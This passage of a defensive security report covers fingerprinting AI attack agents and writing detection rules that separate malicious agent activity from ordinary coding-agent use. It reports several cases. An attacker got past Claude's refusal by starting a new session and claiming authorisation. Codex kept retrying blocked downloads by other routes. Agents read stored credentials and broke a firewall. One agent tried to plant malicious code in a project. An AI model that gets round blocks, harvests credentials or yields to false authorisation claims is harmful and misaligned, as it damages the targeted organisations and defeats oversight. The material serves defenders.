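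The test ran Claude Code only with Claude Opus 5 and used that model in no other harness, so a correct identification of Claude Code could partly reflect the model's habits. The results for the other harnesses are more convincing because they all ran with the same five models.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) avoids this problem for three open-source browsing agents by running all of them with GPT-5.4-mini, so differences between their traces can't come from different models. It treats each commercial agent from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as a single combination of model and harness. Identifying the combination may be enough for a defender, but a researcher who wants to know what Claude does in another harness would need to separate the model's effects from the harness's.

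### What carries over to ordinary servers

Most of the accuracy in *Say Shibboleth* came from information that a normal server never receives, because it doesn't require visitors to name their model or write a risk assessment before it shows them a page. In the published log of Kimi K3, every request carried the client label "curl/7.88.1", which any person or script using that version of curl would also send. Without the declared model name and the notes, the log contains curl requests and their times.

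Of the evidence the decoys collect, shell commands are what an ordinary machine with process auditing is most likely to record too. The SSH decoy in *Say Shibboleth* recorded every command, but Pasquini and colleagues did not try to infer anything from them. Trace therefore remains the main evidence that commands identify a model, and it covers only one scenario and one model per family. Commands probably depend on the task even more than prose does, so a test on unseen tasks would be the most useful next step. The recorded SSH sessions cover 15 models and seven tasks, and they look suitable for such a test.

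Some ordinary services do receive text from agents. Software projects, for example, accept pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a written description. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) examines how to identify coding agents from these requests. The agent that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project during UK AISI's tests would have left this kind of evidence with the project. Support tickets and forum posts may also provide it. Comparing styles would still require known examples of the same kind of writing, because a template made from operator logs may not fit a pull request.

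Evidence about the harness is harder to obtain on a normal system, because a defender can't delay customers' requests to see when each client gives up. If a server happens to be slow, it may record a client closing the connection, but a network fault or an impatient user can also end a connection early. Other network details might help. Pasquini and colleagues recorded the full traffic but did not analyse it, because a fair test would need agents running on many different machines in many places.

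A defender must also decide which sessions to examine. On a public server, scripts may outnumber agents so heavily that even a low false-positive rate would flag more scripts than there are agents. The laboratory tests of models and harnesses did not have this problem because every session came from an agent.

Pasquini and colleagues have begun a small deployment of their decoys on the internet. It has recorded an attack that they attribute to DeepSeek V4.1 in DeepSeek Harness, although they had tested neither. They could not have identified the model by its style, because they had no template for it, but they could have used a name the agent declared. In a real attack, investigators have no known answer to check such a label against, so they would want separate evidence, such as the session logs that exposed Unit 42's attacker or the full instructions that Symantec's honeypot captured.

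A correct label can give investigators a lead, but it does not identify the person behind the attack. Anyone can download Hermes Agent and connect it to a DeepSeek model, and two unrelated attackers who do so may leave very similar traces. If the label identifies a model that only one company hosts, investigators can ask that company to search its logs for the target's address and the time of the attack. If the attacker ran an open-weight model privately, there is no hosting company to ask.

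## Detection rules when the tools are ordinary

A defender can stop an intrusion without knowing which model is behind it. Most companies rely on detection rules, which are conditions that security software checks against recorded events. When an event meets a condition, the software alerts an analyst or blocks the action. Good rules are hard to write when an agent uses the same programs as the company's administrators and developers.

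### Four kinds of rule

| Rule based on | Condition | Example | Ordinary activity that also matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | A certain program starts | nmap starts on a laptop | An administrator checks the network |
| Technique | Events fit a method of attack, whatever program caused them | One machine tries 1,000 ports in a minute | An inventory tool looks for new devices |
| Sequence or lineage | Events occur in a certain order, or one program starts another | A web server starts a command shell | A maintenance script runs |
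| Outcome | A program reaches or changes something valuable, or contacts an unusual destination | A program reads stored passwords | A browser fills in a login form |

Name rules are the simplest, but they suit only programs with little everyday use, such as Metasploit.

A technique rule can match both nmap and a Python script that tries the same ports, but it can go out of date when ordinary software changes. In *When AI agents look like attackers*, the security company Sophos describes a rule, more than five years old, that detects an unusual way of formatting commands in PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting language. Attackers used the formatting as a mild disguise. Coding agents now produce similar formatting in harmless work, so Sophos has had to adjust the rule.

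A lineage rule can miss the agent if it looks only one step back in the chain of programs. An agent usually starts a shell, and the shell starts the utility, so the rule finds only the shell.

Many real rules combine these kinds. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* is an outcome rule, but it applies only to programs on a list of AI products, such as Claude, Cursor and Ollama. Someone has to add new products to the list as they appear.

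### Reconnaissance, access and scripting

Technique rules suit reconnaissance inside a network. They work best on a network sensor, because flow records show a port sweep no matter which program sent it. A process log adds the program's name, but only if the sweep starts on a machine the company manages. Outcome rules help little at this stage because the agent hasn't yet reached anything valuable.

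The location of a scan also matters. Strangers scan public websites all day, so an alert for each scan would be useless. A sweep of the company's servers from an accountant's laptop is rare enough to investigate. In a cloud service, the equivalent of a scan is a series of requests to list accounts, machines and storage. These requests go to the cloud provider, so the defender needs the provider's audit log to see them.

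The right rule for initial access depends on how the agent gets in. If it exploits a flaw in a server, a process lineage rule on that server can work, because a program that serves web pages or processes uploaded files seldom needs to start a shell. The account name won't help, since the commands run under the server's own account. If the agent logs in with a stolen password, the process lineage may look normal, so the defender has to rely on login records. These can show that an account connected from a new address or logged in to a system it had never used before.

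To detect scripts, defenders need outcome rules at the operating-system level on the machine where the scripts run. A developer's computer may start Python thousands of times a day, and the command line may contain only a file name. Endpoint monitoring, security software installed on the computer, can record the files a script opens and the addresses it contacts. If the script runs on the attacker's machine, the defender has only the traffic that reaches the target and must apply a technique rule to that traffic.

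### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate rule can produce mostly false alerts when intrusions are rare. Suppose that a company records 1,000,000 program launches in a day, and 50 of them belong to an intrusion. The base rate b, the share of all launches that belong to the intrusion, is 0.00005. If a rule flags a share r of the intrusion's launches and a share f of the others, the share of alerts that are true, called precision, is:

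precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

A broad rule with a detection rate (r) of 90% and a false-positive rate (f) of 0.1% gives 45 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. A narrower outcome rule with r = 60% and f = 0.001% gives 30 true alerts and about 10 false ones.

| Invented rule | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: r = 90%, f = 0.1% | 45 | about 1,000 | 4% |
| Narrow: r = 60%, f = 0.001% | 30 | about 10 | 75% |

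The false-alert rate f matters far more here than the detection rate r. Even if the broad rule caught all 50 launches, its precision would be under 5%. At five minutes per alert, analysts would need 83 hours a day to review the broad rule's false alerts and 50 minutes to review the narrow rule's. They would need this time even on days with no intrusion.

The narrow rule misses 20 of the 50 launches, but this may not matter if all 50 belong to one intrusion, since a single alert can be enough to start an investigation. If the launches came from ten separate intrusions, the rule could miss some intrusions entirely.

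### Coding agents raise the number of false alerts

A narrow rule is precise only as long as ordinary software rarely does what the rule looks for, and coding agents are making that behavior more common. Sophos examined a week of data from June 2026 on Windows computers where agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex had triggered its rules. Counted by affected machine, 56.2% of hits on rules that block an action fell under Credential Access and 28.8% under Execution, the ATT&CK tactic for running code.

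The largest group of credential hits, 42.6%, came from a rule against programs that decrypt login data saved by a browser. One cause was GStack, a popular set of add-on skills for coding agents, whose browsing skill decrypts this data so that the agent can operate a browser. Sophos considers the activity almost certainly harmless but still thinks blocking it was right.

The agents therefore often triggered the kind of outcome rule that does best in the base-rate example. If agents tripled the narrow rule's false-alert rate to 0.003%, the rule would produce 30 false alerts for its 30 true ones, and its precision would fall from 75% to 50%. Sophos' data can't provide a real value for f, because the percentages show how the hits were distributed, not how often agents ran without triggering a rule. The company describes the analysis as a first pass and says the change in its data is not yet large.

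Another security company, CrowdStrike, reports that agents triggered detection leads at 2.5 times the rate people did in the first quarter of 2026 (Expert Insights, *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior At 2.5 Times The Rate*, 2026). A lead is a reason to investigate, not a confirmed attack. The article doesn't report whether CrowdStrike adjusted for how much work agents and people do, so the figure doesn't show that an agent is riskier than a person doing the same task.

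### Elastic's mapping of the Hugging Face intrusion

After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, Elastic matched each stage of it to rules that its customers can already turn on. It recommends keeping alerts active for four results:

- A data-processing program or web service starts a shell, a downloader or a decoder.
- A program collects credentials from files or from a running program's settings.
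- Someone uses those credentials in an unusual way, such as reading many stored secrets.
- A recently created program or an AI-related one contacts an unusual destination, often after encoding data or splitting it into pieces.

Elastic classifies all four as outcomes, although the first is closer to a lineage rule. It advises customers to keep them enabled even when an approved agent triggers them. For noisier events, such as repeated software installation on a build machine, it suggests exceptions based on process lineage and the machine's role.

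The mapping supports the view that an intrusion by agents can leave familiar evidence, but it doesn't measure how often the rules work. Elastic wrote it after Hugging Face had published the attack path, and used public information and mock data to replay the intrusion through its alert-grouping product. Elastic sells the software that runs the rules, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they fit, though it doesn't claim complete coverage. Measuring the detection rate would require running the rules on the original events and counting the stages they caught. Measuring precision would also require counting the alerts triggered by normal work.

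Detection rules worked less well in a second case. Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* describes an intrusion in which a server running CyberStrikeAI, an agentic attack framework, used eight identities in four Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts over 16 days. Six detection rules each caught only part of the activity, and the company's research team then built two more for it. An analyst who handled the alerts separately could have mistaken the intrusion for several minor problems, and grouping the alerts by identity would still have left up to eight groups.

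These accounts all come from companies that sell detection products. None gives the figures a buyer would need to compare products: the number of agent runs, the alerts in each run, and the false alerts over the same period.

### Attackers using approved AI applications

In late 2026, Elastic published a threat report based on confirmed intrusions and research from April to September. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) describes cases from the report in which attackers ran commands through AI applications already on the victim's computer. One attacker connected remotely to a Windows machine and used Claude Code to prepare tools and contact an outside server. On a Mac, commands run through the ChatGPT desktop application read an internal document about the company's infrastructure and then opened the user's saved passwords.

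The attackers already had access in both cases, and the report does not show a flaw in either application. Mike Nichols, Elastic's general manager for security, said of an agent under an attacker's control that "its activity looks exactly like the employee who installed it". A rule that exempts Claude Code because the company approved it would therefore also exempt an attacker who controls it.

It is unclear how common this is. Help Net Security gives counts for other methods in the report, including 27 confirmed cases of password-stealing malware and 23 of misused remote-support software, but it gives no count for AI applications.

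### Signs that an agent may be at work

Some defenders hope to recognise agents by how they work. Unit 42's *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reports that attackers' agents used standard tools but left distinct operational traces. The main candidate traces are speed, repetition, parallel sessions and malformed commands. Elastic recommends using behavioural signs to sort and investigate alerts, but not as the sole basis for blocking activity.

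The most striking examples involve speed. The 56 AWS requests in 141 milliseconds averaged one every 2.5 milliseconds, faster than anyone could send them by hand. *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* (Underhill, 2026) reports a separate incident, observed by Sysdig, in which attackers went from stolen credentials to AWS administrator access in under ten minutes.

But speed is a sign of automation in general. A model could hardly have chosen each of the 56 requests in turn, so a program probably sent them as a batch. Elastic's rule *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* detects bursts of requests that list cloud resources, and Elastic gives it a low severity because administrators and automated systems also make many such requests in a short time. Malicious code can also be fast without a model. Vectra AI points out that the worms spreading through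 npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, follow fixed code.

The timing of the activity might be more useful for detection than the tools themselves. Elastic Security Labs' *Threat Command* describes five attack frameworks that act in bursts of two to 25 seconds. This would fit an agent's loop, in which activity pauses while the model chooses the next action. But scheduled jobs can also run in bursts, and faster models would shorten the pauses. Better models may also fit more actions into each script, which would make the bursts look more like ordinary automation.

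Repeating a command that has already worked is a promising sign of an AI agent. Hugging Face's responders found duplicate commands seconds apart, which could mean that several agents were doing the same work or that one had lost track of its results. Ordinary retry code normally stops after a success, but monitoring programs repeat successful checks all day. Such repetition should become less common among agents as models and harnesses get better at tracking results, especially if parallel agents share them.

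Trying again with a different method after a block used to suggest a human attacker, but it is now weaker evidence of an attack because harmless coding agents do it routinely. In one Sophos example, OpenAI's Codex tried to download an installer from the official Python website. Sophos' software blocked the download, and Codex tried variations for about ten minutes before switching to another built-in Windows program, which the software also blocked.

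In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents ran many parallel sessions from short-lived environments. Build systems and cloud platforms also create and delete such environments constantly, and a developer may run several coding agents at once. Parallel sessions are more suspicious when one person's credentials appear in many places where that person has never worked. This sign won't necessarily weaken as models improve, because the number of sessions depends largely on the operator's design and budget.

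Of the four signs, malformed commands have the best numerical support, since 35.9% of the agent's commands in Happe and Cito's 2025 test were invalid. The Hugging Face records also show technically strong actions followed by broken commands, which is more informative than a typing error alone. However, people, faulty scripts and developers' own agents make mistakes too, and many malformed commands probably never reach the target. This sign is also the most likely of the four to fade as models improve.

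Some mistakes are more visible to the target. Gambit Security researchers studied an attacker who used Claude Code against six organisations in June 2026. At an Australian energy utility, the agent edited a firewall's configuration and the firewall became unreachable, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026). Administrators also cause such outages by accident. The attacker's AI-assisted activity also left descriptions of reconnaissance and revealing labels in victims' systems. This text can be strong evidence because it may include the purpose of an action, but an agent doing legitimate security work could write the same words.

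All these signs distinguish automation from a person better than they distinguish an intruder from a legitimate user. On a network where staff already use coding agents, a defender who detects one still needs to find out who is directing it and whether the task is permitted.

### Whether to trust approved agents by default

The practical reason to trust approved agents is the number of alerts they would otherwise trigger. According to DQ Channels, an alert for every unusual action by an AI application could overwhelm a security team, while trusting the application by default could hide an attack. Coding agents start shells, install packages and contact websites in normal use. Analysts who close hundreds of harmless alerts about these actions each day may close a real one by habit. Blocking the actions also interrupts developers, who may then look for ways to avoid the controls.

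A company can try to reduce false alerts with a narrow exception. HawkinsOperations, a security practitioner's website, describes a filter that ignores PowerShell only when it starts under Codex from a known installation folder and version. PowerShell started by any other unusual program still raises an alert. If such an exception removed 800 of the broad rule's 1,000 false alerts in the invented example, and no true alerts, precision would rise from 4% to about 18%. But if an attacker worked through the approved copy of Codex, the exception could remove true alerts too.

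The intrusions in Elastic's report are part of the case against default trust. Even without an outside attacker, an approved agent can follow malicious instructions in a file or do something its user didn't intend. Sophos describes a Claude Code session that closed the browser, ran a script that read the browser's stored credentials, and listed passwords saved in Windows. The session had started with Claude Code's approval requests turned off. Sophos says the password listing alone would justify a call from an analyst, although it doesn't establish that the session was malicious.

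Elastic describes another ambiguous case, on a developer's Mac in July 2026. Shells running under Claude Code logged in to a web application through a temporary public address and requested figures on spending and advertising. The session then opened a tunnel, which makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet, and set it to restart automatically. Several rules fired, but none covered the whole sequence.

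Elastic left open whether the developer was managing a private dashboard with the agent's help or someone was setting up lasting access to the computer. The tunnel service's poor reputation score didn't settle the question, because both developers and attackers use such services. Asking the laptop's owner would probably have settled it faster than adding another detection rule.

Exceptions to detection rules should depend on the risk of an action rather than the product that performed it. A company can record routine activity, such as an agent starting a shell, without sending an alert each time. It should still send alerts when an agent reads stored passwords, installs a program that starts automatically or opens a tunnel. Some of these alerts will be false, but a mistake in one of these actions could be serious even if the agent's user meant no harm.

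The same approach gives more weight to an agent's involvement when something else is already suspicious. Elastic (2026) gives a risk score of 99 to a rule that fires only when its endpoint software raises an alert about a program that is, or was started by, an AI coding tool or assistant. Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* describes a separate rule that reports agents started with approval prompts turned off. Developers often use that setting for speed, so a company using the rule needs a policy on when they may.

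### Making an authorised test recognisable

Authorised testers create the same difficulty on purpose, because their agents carry out real attack steps. Using a penetration-testing framework doesn't show that a test is authorised. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) deals with intrusions by attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks. Elastic Security Labs reports that none of the five frameworks it covers, including ARTEX, enforces authorisation in its code.

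A statement in the prompt doesn't prove that a test is authorised. In one of the intrusions Gambit studied, Claude refused to continue after it recognised a live system with no confirmed permission. The attacker opened a new session and claimed to have authorisation, and Claude complied. The defender therefore needs confirmation from a person or record outside the agent's control.

Before the run, testers should set up fixed source addresses and accounts used only for the test, and give the defenders the start and end times, the permitted targets and the name of someone who can stop the run at once. A run number in web requests can help match them to the harness log later. Anyone who sees the number could copy it, so defenders should rely on it only when the address, account and time also match what was agreed. If the test is meant to find out whether the security team notices an intrusion,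 testers can give these details to one or two trusted managers instead.

Elastic advises customers to update their allow-lists (lists of permitted exceptions) for automation they know to be harmless. For a penetration test, labeling the alerts would be safer than suppressing them. OpenAI's response to the June port sweep showed that knowing a test caused an alert isn't enough, so the label should include the test's scope. Any contact with a machine outside that scope should raise an urgent alert and stop the run.

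After a test, testers can compare the times of executed commands in the harness log with the times of the defender's alerts. Suppose an agent executed 400 commands, 120 of which reached the target, and the defender's rules flagged 30 of those 120. The detection rate is 25%, because the rules could only have detected commands that reached the target. Dividing by all 400 would give a misleading 7.5%. The testers should also report how long the first alert took and how many false alerts the same rules produced during normal work.
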